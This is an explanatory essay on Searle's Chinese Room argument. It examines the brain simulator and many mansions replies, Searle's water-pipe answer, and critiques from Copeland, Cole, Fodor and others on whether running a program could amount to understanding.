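# The brain simulator reply and the many mansions reply to Searle's Chinese Room

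## The Chinese Room argument and the replies Searle answered

The Chinese Room is an argument in the philosophy of mind against the view that a computer can understand language simply by running the right program. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. The man runs the program without understanding any Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 27 comments by other researchers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Philosophers still disagree on whether the argument is sound.

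Searle had already tried the example on people working in artificial intelligence, and his article answers the six objections he heard most often. Two of them concern what the brain does. The brain simulator reply is that a program that reproduced the neuron firings of a Chinese speaker would understand Chinese. The many mansions reply is that future machines of some other kind could have whatever understanding requires. The strength of either reply depends on exactly what Searle was attacking.

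### The claim that programs understand stories

Searle distinguishes weak AI from strong AI. Weak AI, which he accepts, is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, for instance because they let psychologists state and test their hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the view that the right program is enough for a computer to understand and have other mental states, and that the program also explains how people do so.

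Searle's example is the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who wrote programs that answer questions about short stories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the program as the Script Applier Mechanism, or SAM, which Schank published with Robert Abelson in 1977. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script", a stored representation of the kind of knowledge people have about restaurants.

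Everyone agreed that the program produced such answers, but they disputed whether it literally understood the story. Searle adds in a note that he is not attributing the claim that it did to Schank himself, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Schank writing in 1978 that SAM "understands stories" in domains it has knowledge about. Searle did not want his argument to depend on the details of Schank's work. He meant it to cover any computer simulation of a human mental ability, and the brain simulator reply challenges this generality.

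Searle is concerned with literal understanding. He does not object when people say that an automatic door knows when to open, because they are speaking loosely about a tool that serves their own purposes. He also grants that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English fully, French less well, German even less well and Chinese not at all. He claims that the programmed computer has no understanding, as with his Chinese, rather than partial understanding, as with his German.

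### Inside the room

Searle proposes to test a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way all minds do according to the theory. So he imagines himself in the computer's place, locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which to him is just squiggles. He then gets a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, for which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which shapes.

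Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rulebook the "program". With practice he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's.

For comparison, the man in the room also receives stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To people outside, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he knows what the English stories are about and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about, or even that they are stories.

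The rules are "formal" because the man can apply them by recognizing symbols from their shapes alone. More generally, the formal structure of a process is its pattern of states and transitions, regardless of what the process consists of or what it means. A physical system instantiates, or implements, a program when its states change as the program prescribes. Both a silicon chip and a man with a rulebook can do this. Searle cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed how to construct a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

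In the Chinese case, the man lacks intentionality, the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. A vague anxiety with no object is a mental state without intentionality. When Searle denies that the program produces understanding, he means that it produces no states that are about hamburgers, restaurants or anything else for the one who runs it.

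### The argument in three lines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the part of the argument that stays close to the room the "narrow" argument, and sets it out roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing in Chinese such that whatever runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

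Both premises concern what could happen, whether or not anyone has written the program. Some philosophers have therefore recast the argument in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity.

The second premise must hold for every program, because strong AI is the claim that *some* program is enough. If Searle showed only that he could run Schank's program without understanding, a defender could agree and propose a better program. Searle accepts this requirement: "I can have any formal program you like, but I still understand nothing." He reasons that a human being can always follow formal rules without knowing what the symbols mean. Some critics dispute even this. The Stanford entry mentions Mark Sprevak, who in 2007 questioned whether a system such as a man in a room can run every program.

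Searle is more careful about the other half of strong AI, the claim that programs explain human understanding. The Chinese Room argument, if it works, shows that a program is not sufficient for understanding, but Searle admits he has not shown that programs play no part when people understand English. He says only that nobody has given a reason to think they do.

Ten years later, Searle put the core of the argument in one sentence, which the computer scientist John McCarthy copied into his *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990): a system such as Searle himself could implement a program for understanding Chinese without understanding any Chinese. By then he also had a more abstract version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as three premises and a conclusion. Programs are formal, minds have contents, and formal structure (syntax) is neither the same as meaning (semantics)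 nor enough to produce it, so programs are not enough for minds. The room is no longer one of the premises, but it is meant to make the third believable, so a fault in the thought experiment is still a fault in the later version.

The argument's wider target is functionalism, the view that something is a belief or a pain because of its causal role, not its material. Similarly, a doorstop is a doorstop because of what it does, whether it is made of wood or rubber. Computational functionalism holds that the relevant role is a role in a computation, so any material that runs the right computation should have the mental state. If Searle is right about the room, computational functionalism is false.

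### The systems reply and the memorized rulebook

Under the first premise, whatever runs the program would understand Chinese, but the second premise is about a man. Defenders of the systems reply think the man is not what runs the program. He is only one part of the arrangement that produces the answers, along with a ledger of rules, scratch paper and banks of Chinese symbols. They grant that he understands no Chinese and attribute the understanding to the whole system. Georges Rey, one of many defenders of this reply listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared the man to a computer's central processing unit.

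Searle answers by having the man memorize the rules and the symbols and do all the calculations in his head. The man can even work outdoors. Everything in the system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Since the system is just a part of him, Searle says, it cannot understand Chinese either. Searle reuses this argument later, after replacing the symbols with water pipes, by suggesting that the man could operate the pipes in his imagination.

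Searle anticipates the reply that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He responds that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He argues that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it uses a program to produce the right outputs, and whether that reason is good enough is the point in dispute. By the same standard, he adds, his stomach would understand something, because at some level of description it also processes information and runs programs.

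McCarthy answered this within months in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), where he called the man Mr. Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr. Jekyll. He wrote that everyone will agree Hyde does not understand Chinese, but Jekyll may, provided that certain other conditions for understanding hold. The two share a body, and Hyde interprets the program that specifies Jekyll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that David Cole and Ned Block also compared the memorizer to someone with multiple personalities. Cole also considered questions about topics other than restaurants. If someone asks in Chinese how tall you are or what you had for breakfast, the answers will not describe Searle, and his beliefs and memories will have had no part in producing them. If anyone understands the questions, it is apparently someone other than Searle.

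Jack Copeland's objection, from the same entry, is to the inference itself. Modules in our brains solve tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls, though most people who catch them could not solve such equations. So a part of a person can do something that the person cannot. Searle's argument requires that no part of the man can understand what the man does not, and the memorizing story gives no reason to believe that. It moves the system inside his head but leaves open what the system understands.

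Searle is right that his opponents have not shown that the system understands. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who has defended the argument in print, judged in 1989 that it does work against the systems reply. But Searle set out to prove that the system does not understand. To block that proof, his opponents need only show that the man's ignorance of Chinese does not rule out understanding in the system, and on that narrower question they seem to have the stronger case.

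### The six replies

Searle attaches to each reply the universities where he met it. In his order they are:

1. The systems reply (Berkeley): the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system to which he belongs does.
2. The robot reply (Yale): a computer that controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, and so dealt with the world, would understand.
3. The brain simulator reply (Berkeley and M.I.T.): a program that simulated the neuron firings of a Chinese speaker who is answering questions about stories would understand them.
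4. The combination reply (Berkeley and Stanford): a robot with a brain-simulating computer in its head and fully human behavior would, taken as one system, have intentionality.
5. The other minds reply (Yale): we know that other people understand only from their behavior, so a computer that behaves as well deserves the same verdict.
6. The many mansions reply (Berkeley): AI need not stay with today's computers, and one day people will build devices with whatever causal processes understanding needs.

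The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the systems reply to Yale, but Searle attributes it to Berkeley in his paper, and McCarthy also called it the Berkeley answer in April 1980.

Some of these objections concede part of Searle's argument from the start. He notes that defenders of the robot reply, by adding causal relations with the outside world, tacitly admit that cognition is more than symbol manipulation. He then argues that the addition does not help. If the man were inside the robot and some of his incoming symbols came, unknown to him, from its camera, he would have more symbols to process but would understand no more than before.

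The brain simulator reply concedes less. Its defenders can abandon Schank's program, which works with stored information about restaurants, because nobody has to think that a brain works that way. They still hold that running the right program is enough for understanding, but they propose one that simulates the brain synapse by synapse. The first premise of the narrow argument is therefore unchanged, and Searle has to defend the second again for the new program, which he does with the water pipes example.

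Defenders of the many mansions reply abandon the principle of strong AI. They are willing to assume that Searle is right about programs, and they look for understanding in machines that would have the necessary causal processes by some other means. Searle says he has no real objection, except that this redefines strong AI. He introduces this reply and the other minds reply as two that "really miss the point". He never says that of the brain simulator reply, though he calls it an odd one for a partisan of AI to make.

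## What the brain simulator reply claims

The brain works largely through neurons, cells that "fire" by sending brief electrical signals and affect one another at junctions called synapses. As Searle states the brain simulator reply, its defenders propose a program that simulates the actual sequence of firings at the synapses of a native Chinese speaker who is understanding stories and answering questions about them. The machine takes in the stories and questions, simulates the formal structure of how a Chinese speaker's brain processes them, and gives answers in Chinese.

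Searle lets the defenders add that the machine runs many programs in parallel, as brains presumably do. Churchland and Churchland (1990) note in *Could a Machine Think?* that the retina, for example, sends almost a million separate signals to the next stage of the visual system at once. Searle's argument still applies to a parallel machine. Chalmers (1992) points out in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* that researchers usually run neural network models on ordinary computers. A man with a rulebook could work through the same steps one at a time, only far more slowly.

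### The premises

Searle presents the reply as a short speech ending in questions. Written out as an argument, it needs three premises:

1. A Chinese speaker understands the stories because of what happens at the synapses of her brain.
2. The machine has the same formal structure as those events.
3. No other difference between the speaker and the machine matters for understanding.
4. Therefore the machine understands the stories.

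Searle accepts that understanding comes from the brain, and he takes it as an empirical fact that certain brain processes are enough for intentionality. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that a machine could copy the formal structure of those processes. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he later called it obvious that a computer could simulate the brain's operations, at least under some description.

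Searle rejects the claim that no other difference between the brain and the machine matters. When a neuron fires, chemicals cross the synapse, while in the machine a number in memory might change from 0 to 1. Events at synapses have a chemistry as well as a pattern, so even if they produce understanding, it doesn't follow that the pattern alone would. Functionalists think it would. Searle calls the pattern a "formal shadow" of what the brain does. Neither side can assume it is right, since the Chinese Room was supposed to test functionalism.

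Jerry Fodor, who helped to develop the computational theory of mind, raised a different objection. In a 1980 comment on Searle's article, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed that running the same program as a person's brain is not enough to have that person's beliefs. He thought that beliefs about the world also require the right causal connections to it. A Chinese speaker has seen hamburgers and perhaps eaten them, whereas a simulator on a laboratory bench has done neither. This objection does not refute functionalism, and a defender can try to answer it by giving the simulator a body.

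### Would Chinese speakers fail the test too?

The defenders also argue that if we refuse to say that the machine understands, we would have to deny that Chinese speakers understand. They see no difference, at the level of the synapses, between the computer's program and the brain's.

Searle can agree that the simulator and a Chinese speaker's brain run the same program, and still deny that the simulator understands Chinese without denying that the speaker does. He thinks that people instantiate any number of programs, but that this isn't what makes them understand English or Chinese. Similarly, a piano and a silent practice keyboard can go through the same sequence of key presses, but only the piano makes music. Understanding may differ from music in this respect, but defenders of the reply would have to show that it does, and pointing to the shared program doesn't show it.

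The challenge puts some pressure on Searle to say how the machine differs from the brain. He answers that the machine lacks the brain's ability to produce intentional states. This answer does not specify which features of the brain produce them.

Searle can't rule out understanding in the machine merely because its parts mean nothing in themselves. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil applied the Chinese Room argument to the brain itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that a brain works by manipulating concentrations of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, and that these also mean nothing in themselves. If meaningless parts rule out understanding in the machine, they should rule it out in people too, yet Searle takes for granted that people understand. He therefore needs a reason why meaningless parts are enough for understanding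 in people but not in the machine.

The brain simulator reply is a harder challenge for Searle than the other minds reply, which appeals only to behavior. Searle answers the other minds reply by saying that the dispute is over what we attribute to other people, not how we know that they have it. Defenders of the brain simulator reply can accept this because they compare what goes on inside the speaker and the machine, and they have a theory about which part of it makes up understanding.

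### Replaying a recording and following a rule

A machine could simulate someone's neuron firings in two ways. One is to record every firing in a speaker's brain while she answers a particular question, and have the machine replay the recording. The other is to find the rules by which each neuron responds to the neurons connected to it, and have the machine apply those rules to any input.

A circuit with two inputs and one output is enough to show the difference. The first input has a weight of 0.6 and the second has a weight of 0.5. The output unit adds the weights of the inputs that are firing and fires if the total is at least 1.0. Both inputs together give 1.1, so the output fires. Either input alone gives less than 1.0, so the output doesn't fire.

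Suppose someone records the circuit when both inputs fire. The recording consists of three events: the first input fires, the second input fires, and the output fires. A machine that plays it back will repeat these events whatever signals arrive from outside.

| First input | Second input | Total | Output under the rule | Output of the replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fires | fires | 1.1 | fires | fires |
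| fires | silent | 0.6 | silent | fires |
| silent | fires | 0.5 | silent | fires |
| silent | silent | 0 | silent | fires |

The replay matches every firing in the circuit on the recorded occasion. If either input changes, the replay no longer matches the circuit, but the rule still gives the right result.

Searle's restaurant stories illustrate the difference between replaying a speaker's brain activity and running the rules of her brain. In one story, a customer storms out over a burnt hamburger. In another, a customer is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip. Asked whether the customer ate the hamburger, people answer no for the first story and yes for the second. A machine that replayed a speaker's brain activity from the first story would answer no both times, while a machine that ran the rules of her brain would answer as she would.

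One could try to repair the replay by storing a recording for every possible input. The toy circuit would need only four, but each additional input doubles the number, so a circuit with 30 inputs would need more than a billion. Even a complete set of recordings would work differently from the circuit. In the circuit, the output fires because the inputs do, whereas in a replay it fires because that event comes next in the recording. Cutting the circuit's connection from the first input would therefore keep the output from firing.

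The difference between a replay and a simulation matters to functionalism, which holds that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role. A recorded firing that causes nothing further in the simulated brain doesn't have the role of the original. A replay also doesn't instantiate the brain's program, because a program specifies what would happen for inputs that never arrive as well as for those that do, and a replay only reproduces what happened in one case.

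One argument for the replay is that a person's understanding at a given moment depends only on what is happening in her brain then, not on what would have happened if someone had asked her another question. If so, a perfect replay leaves nothing out. But a defender who makes this argument has to explain why the causal connections between the firings don't matter, since the brain's organization was supposed to matter and its material wasn't.

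Searle's wording supports two readings of the simulation, as a recording of neuron firings or as a set of rules for producing them. The phrase "the actual sequence of neuron firings" suggests a recording, as does the Stanford entry's paraphrase, "every nerve, every firing". But Searle's machine also takes in stories and questions and gives out answers, which makes sense only if its answers depend on the questions. When he discusses the combination reply, he describes a computer programmed with all the *synapses* of a human brain. Synapses are the connections through which neurons affect one another, so this is closer to a set of rules than to a record of events.

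The rule version is stronger, and it is the only one that tests strong AI. Strong AI's claim was about programs for conversing in Chinese. A recording can't converse, so a replay that understood nothing would not count against that claim.

The rules would have to cover much more than the toy circuit does. Its output depends only on its present inputs, but a speaker answering a question about a story has to remember the story. Churchland and Churchland describe connections that run back from later groups of neurons to earlier ones, so that what the brain does next depends partly on its current state as well as on signals from the senses. They also note that a neuron's rate of firing varies continuously with its input, whereas the toy unit is either on or off. A simulator would still be a program, but an enormous one, because it would need the state of the whole brain at the start and rules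 for how that state changes.

### An odd reply for a partisan of AI?

Before answering the reply, Searle complains that he had thought the whole idea of strong AI was that we can find out how the mind works without finding out how the brain works. If researchers had to understand the brain first, he says, "we wouldn't bother with AI." On the strong AI view, mental operations are computations, and different kinds of brain can carry them out just as different computers can run the same program. In Scientific American (1990), he gave the usual slogan for this view as "The mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware."

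This fairly describes much of the research at the time. According to Churchland and Churchland, classical AI set out to find the pattern of inputs and outputs characteristic of intelligence, and then the most efficient program that would produce it. Its researchers reasoned that a machine's material has no essential bearing on what it computes, and that machines with quite different designs and programs can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They concluded that the particular way the brain produces those outputs "just doesn't matter".

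Someone who proposes a brain simulator can still hold that the material is irrelevant, but has to give up the view that any program with the right inputs and outputs will do. This changes how they would look for the program, but it doesn't affect the claim Searle set out to refute, which is that *some* program is enough for understanding.

Neurophysiology might be the only practical route to a program for understanding Chinese, but that program, once found, might still be enough for understanding. Suppose an engineer wants a copy of a chess program but can't get the code, so she works it out by tracing the circuits of the one computer that runs it. Although she had to study that computer's hardware closely, the program she recovers will play chess on any other suitable machine.

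According to Chalmers, almost all AI researchers thought programs of this kind were possible, although nobody had yet written one. The symbolic school expected them to compute with symbols that each stand for something, such as an elephant or a restaurant. Connectionists expected networks of simple units in which no single unit stands for anything, and meaning belongs to patterns of activity across many of them. Both thought that the details stop mattering below a certain level, but they disagreed about where that level was. The brain simulator reply puts it at the neurons and synapses, which Chalmers suspects may be lower than necessary.

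The philosopher Andy Clark made this into a version of functionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark agrees with Searle in *Microcognition* (1989) that a computer running Schank's program understands nothing about restaurants, but he blames the kind of program. He argues that systems that apply rules to sentence-like symbols lack the "variable and flexible substructures" that brains have. His "microfunctionalism" holds that the functional roles that matter for having a mind are fine-grained, at about the level of the units in a neural network. Following William Lycan, he accepts that a system might have the right functional organization, described in large enough units, and no conscious experience. He denies that this refutes functionalism about smaller units.

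The reply isn't odd for a microfunctionalist, who has every reason to study neurons because the relevant program may be visible only at that scale. Microfunctionalism also explains how Schank's program could fail without every program failing, but it doesn't show that a fine-grained program would succeed. Searle meant his argument to cover every formal program, and a complete description of a neural network is as formal as a script about restaurants, so Clark's view gives him no reason to expect a different result from a fine-grained program.

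Searle's complaint is more damaging to strong AI's other claim, that the program explains how people understand. Engineers might copy a brain synapse by synapse without knowing what any part contributes. If the copy understood Chinese, they would have shown that a program can be enough for understanding, but they might still not know how understanding works. Someone defending the explanatory claim must also explain what the simulated neurons do together, and the simulation alone doesn't explain that.

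### The simulator inside a robot

The combination reply, as Searle reports it, puts the brain simulator in a robot that behaves just like a person and attributes a mind to the whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most defenders of the brain simulator reply probably meant something like this all along, since a brain normally gets its input from sense organs. The combination would also partly satisfy Fodor, although he did not accept a robot connected to the world through a man in its head.

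The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up Searle's response as "zero times three is naught", meaning that three replies that fail separately also fail together. This would be too quick as an argument. It works only if the body, the simulated brain and the appeal to the whole system each contribute nothing to understanding, and showing that each is insufficient doesn't show that it contributes nothing. In the toy circuit, neither input can make the output fire alone, but the two together can.

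Searle first concedes that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute intentionality to the robot, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks the simulated brain has nothing to do with this. We would assume from the robot's appearance and behavior that it had mental states like ours and some inner mechanism able to produce them, and we wouldn't need to know what was in its head.

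He then argues that we would drop the assumption if we could explain the robot's behavior another way, "especially if we knew it had a formal program". If we found the man and his rulebook inside, as in Searle's answer to the robot reply, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". Searle contrasts the robot with dogs and apes, which he says we credit with mental states because we can't make sense of their behavior otherwise and can see that they are made of similar stuff to us.

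It is uncertain whether people would actually stop attributing a mind to the machine. The Stanford entry describes an episode of *The Twilight Zone*, mentioned by Steven Pinker, in which the protagonist knows from the start that his companion is an android and falls in love anyway. His love is poor evidence that the android has a mind. But Searle needs to show that we *ought* to withdraw the attribution, whatever people would do.

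Being able to explain the robot's behavior without mentioning beliefs doesn't show that it has none. A complete account of the neurons firing in a person's brain might explain every movement she makes without mentioning what she believes or wants, but Searle wouldn't conclude that she has no beliefs. He thinks her brain processes cause her mental states, so an explanation in terms of neurons doesn't compete with one in terms of beliefs. Defenders of the combination reply think the same about the robot's program. To treat the two cases differently, Searle has to assume that a program, unlike a brain, doesn't produce mental states, which is the conclusion he is defending.

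Searle does have one reason that doesn't depend on that conclusion. We credited the robot with a mind because we supposed it worked by something like our own mechanism. If we learn that its mechanism is very different, those grounds are weaker, whether or not programs can understand. How much weaker depends on how different the mechanism is. A man matching symbols by rules he doesn't understand looks nothing like a brain, but a working model of every synapse resembles one in its organization, though not in its material. Searle passes over this resemblance in his story of the dummy.

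Searle also cannot explain what the robot lacks by pointing to its interactions with the world. Chalmers quotes him as saying, in his 1980 response to his critics, that he could have exactly the same mental states if he were a brain in a vat. For Searle, whether the robot has mental states therefore depends on whether the mechanism in its head can produce intentionality. Discovering that this mechanism is a program might give us reason to suspend judgment about the robot, but it would justify calling the robot a dummy only if Searle had already shown that no program can understand.

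## Searle's water pipes and the question of who understands

Searle answers the brain simulator reply by imagining that the man in the room operates an elaborate set of water pipes with valves between them. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up in an English program which valves to turn on and off. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and once he has turned on all the right faucets, Searle writes, the Chinese answers "pop out" at the far end of the pipes.

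This arrangement has the features that defenders of the reply asked for. Searle asks where the understanding is, and makes four claims:

1. The man does not understand Chinese.
2. The water pipes do not understand Chinese.
3. The view that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese is absurd.
4. In any case, the man could do without the pipes and carry out all the "neuron firings" in his imagination.

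If he is right, a system can have the whole formal structure of a Chinese speaker's brain at work and still understand nothing.

### The man at the valves

Searle has good reason to say that the man doesn't understand Chinese, since the man's rules specify which valves to turn but never what a symbol means. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, mentions the objection that the man understands Chinese without knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2002 version by Larry Hauser, who argued that Searle could be wrong even if it seems obvious to him that he understands nothing. People can be wrong about themselves, but an unconscious understanding of Chinese should affect what the man does, and he would keep turning valves if someone shouted in Chinese that the building was on fire.

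It is less clear what the man's ignorance shows. Searle does not say outright whether the man turns every valve or only the input valves, leaving the water to work the rest. Searle's phrase "all the right firings" suggests every valve. In that case, one firing leads to another only because the man consults the program, and the water does little except record his progress. If the water worked the later valves, the man would be more like someone typing a question into a computer, and nobody expects the typist to understand whatever the computer understands.

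Jerry Fodor objected to having a man carry out the steps. In a 1991 exchange with Searle, which the Stanford entry describes, he argued that a system instantiates a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step. In Searle's setup, the causation is indirect because a man reads each symbol and then obeys a rule. Fodor concluded that the setup does not instantiate the program that a Chinese speaker's brain does, and so has no bearing on whether that program is enough for speaking Chinese.

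Searle called Fodor's objection perhaps the most desperate criticism of all and complained that Fodor gave no argument for it. Fodor's condition looks too strict. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program written in ordinary English for a person to carry out by hand, and that person seems to be running the program. But being right about this helps Searle little. A defender can let the water work the valves, so that the man is no longer in between and his ignorance of Chinese no longer matters much.

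### The pipes, and the man and pipes together

Searle gives no argument that the pipes don't understand. If he means idle pipes, everyone agrees, and a brain whose neurons have stopped firing doesn't understand stories either. If he means the pipes in operation, with the valves opening and closing according to the program, he is already talking about the whole system. Defenders of the brain simulator reply think this system does understand, so they will not accept his claim without a reason.

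Searle gives no argument against the idea that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese, and only calls it absurd. He calls the two together a "conjunction", the word he also used for the man and his bits of paper in answering the systems reply. The word makes the idea sound sillier than it is, because it applies equally to a man asleep next to a heap of pipes, which nobody thinks understands Chinese. The idea's defenders are talking about a process in which billions of events depend on one another as events in a brain do.

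A person and a set of instructions can also do together what neither can do alone. Someone who has never heard of chess could follow Turing's paper program, pass moves on slips under a door, and give an opponent outside a decent game. Searle could fairly answer that producing good moves is not the same as understanding chess. The example therefore doesn't settle whether a whole can understand what its parts do not, but neither does calling the idea absurd.

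### Leibniz's mill

David Cole notes in the Stanford entry that the water-pipe example depends on different evidence from the original room. In the room, Searle relied on his own failure to understand Chinese. With the pipes, he only helps run the system, and if the example persuades us, it is because of what Cole calls "our Leibnizian intuition that water-works don't understand". A person can tell by introspection whether he understands Chinese, but not whether a waterworks does.

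The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz described a similar case in section 17 of his *Monadology*. He imagined a machine built to think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on one another, but nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something simple, without parts, and not to a machine or any other compound thing.

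Searle cannot accept Leibniz's conclusion, because a brain is a compound thing. As the Stanford entry points out, someone who walked between the neurons of an enormously enlarged brain would at best see squirts of neurotransmitters, and nothing that explained the experience of understanding a language. Failing to find understanding this way would count against brains as much as against mills, which is the difficulty Kurzweil raised about neurotransmitters. Searle trusts the intuition about the pipes but not the one about the enlarged neurons because, he claims, the pipes lack the brain's causal properties. If that claim is true, he doesn't need the intuition to show that the pipes don't understand.

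Other critics have attacked Searle's reliance on intuition. Ned Block wrote in his 1980 comment that "Searle's argument depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think", and added that we should sometimes overrule such intuitions. Steven Pinker cites a science fiction story about aliens who discover that human heads are full of meat and then cannot believe that humans think.

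In 1984, Cole constructed an example to support the opposite intuition. He imagined that each of his neurons is conscious and aware of receiving neurotransmitters and releasing them to its neighbors. These neurons would find it implausible that their activity adds up to someone who understands English, but they would be wrong. Even if they thought only in Chinese, this would not show that Cole doesn't understand English.

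Cole's example is about a brain, which everyone agrees can understand, so it gives no positive reason to think that pipes can. It does show that those who carry out the steps may be badly placed to judge the result. We can be sure without a philosophical argument that Chicago's water supply understands nothing, but our confidence comes from experience with ordinary plumbing, which never answers questions and isn't organized like a brain. Searle asks us to extend that confidence to a system unlike any that people have seen.

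### Doing the firings in imagination

Searle addresses his last step to anyone still tempted to think that the man and pipes together understand Chinese. He removes the pipes and has the man do everything in his head, as with the memorized rulebook. The man's report that he understands no Chinese then counts as evidence again, because he is the only one there.

To run the water pipes in his imagination, the man would have to remember at every moment which valves are open and work out which to turn next, because imaginary water doesn't flow by itself. No real person could use his own brain to keep track of a whole brain's synapses. Searle says only that the man could do it "in principle", so he may imagine a man with a far better memory than ours. But then he is asking us what it would be like to be someone with mental powers we can hardly conceive of, which makes our answers less reliable.

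Even if the man can simulate the water pipes in his imagination, he then contains the system, which is different from being identical with it. As with the memorized rulebook, Searle must assume that no part of a person can understand what the person does not. Copeland calls this the Part-Of principle in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (*Synthese*, 1993).

Copeland gives a more elaborate counterexample than his modules for catching cricket balls. In it, fanatical AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without impairing any of his faculties. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the logic of statements about the past and the future. The man lies strapped to a couch and watches formulas go by on a screen. A part of him is proving them, though he can't prove them himself and doesn't even know what they mean.

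Searle might insist that the victim can prove the theorems, since part of his brain does, but the victim would sincerely deny it. Copeland argues that if Searle sets this denial aside, he can't treat the other man's denial that he understands Chinese as decisive. Copeland also thinks Searle can't keep the principle for understanding alone, because Searle has written elsewhere that he finds nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English, and so already applies "understands" to a part of a person.

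Searle could point out that the patch of cortex in Copeland's victim runs by itself, while the man with the imaginary pipes deliberately performs every step. In his 1980 paper, Searle remarks that the Chinese subsystem is really a part of the English one, a part that shuffles meaningless symbols by English rules. He could therefore limit the Part-Of principle to processes that a person consciously carries out. Copeland's victim would then no longer be a counterexample, but Searle would have to explain why a process that could otherwise understand Chinese would lose this ability because somebody performs it on purpose.

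The Stanford entry suggests a comparison more favorable to Searle. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the head. Their example is Otto, who is losing his memory and uses a notebook to record what he would otherwise forget. If Otto can regain an ability by moving information out of his head, then Searle should be able to gain the system's abilities by memorizing the rulebook. Since he doesn't come to understand Chinese, perhaps the system never did. But Otto can read his notebook, so he learns where to go when he looks up an address. The man with the pipes in his head never learns anything from them about hamburgers, so he is not in Otto's position, and his failure to benefit from the system is little evidence of what the system can or can't do.

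### Virtual minds

According to the virtual mind reply, running a program may create a new mind, distinct from both the operator and the physical system as a whole, and this mind would be what understands. Marvin Minsky, and Aaron Sloman with Monica Croucher, suggested this reply when Searle's article first appeared. The Stanford entry compares such minds to characters in a video game. A console might run one character who is clever and speaks only Chinese and another who is stupid and speaks only English. The console cannot be both, so neither character is the same thing as the console.

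Defenders of this reply take strong AI to claim that running the program creates understanding of Chinese, and they leave open who has it. In the first premise of the narrow argument, the claim is instead that whatever runs the program comes to understand Chinese. On the defenders' version, the ignorance of the man, or of the plumbing, is no evidence against strong AI.

Cole developed the reply in 1991 by imagining a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in the two languages express different memories and beliefs, and each answerer denies knowing the other's language. Cole argues that, judging by the answers, there are two minds. Because they have incompatible properties, they can't be identical with each other, and neither can be identical with the one person running the program.

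Searle's defenders can say that one novelist can also write dialogue for two characters who share no language, without bringing either of them into existence. A game character may be clever in the story but have no actual intelligence. Cole's example does not rule this out, but he concludes only that if running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, that mind is not the operator's. The operator's ignorance of Chinese therefore does not show that nothing understands it. Cole would need a further argument to show that the mind exists.

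Tim Maudlin reached a similar verdict in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989). The paper centers on Olympia, an imaginary system of buckets that transfer water and so carry out the steps of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer. Maudlin used Olympia to attack the view that a machine could be conscious just because of the computation it performs, but he still thought that the Chinese Room argument failed here. He wrote that Searle "has done nothing to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", meaning two minds that exist at the same time with no access to each other.

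In 2002, John Haugeland identified what may be the source of the trouble. Searle meant his test to show what it would be like if the theory were true of his own mind. But in the room, and at the valves, his mind works as it always did, and he uses it to carry out the operations that, according to the theory, are enough for another mind. His experience therefore shows what it is like to implement a mind, and the theory makes no prediction about that.

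Stevan Harnad defended Searle against the virtual mind reply in a published exchange with Patrick Hayes and Don Perlis in 1992, and the Stanford entry reports that he scornfully dismissed it as a heroic resort to metaphysics. His reaction is understandable, because positing a second mind should not be enough to rescue a lost argument about the first. With Schank's program, the only evidence for the extra mind is a few sensible answers about restaurants. But defenders of the brain simulator reply have better evidence. Their program reproduces the organization of a brain that did have a mind, which gives them some reason, apart from the program's answers, to expect a mind.

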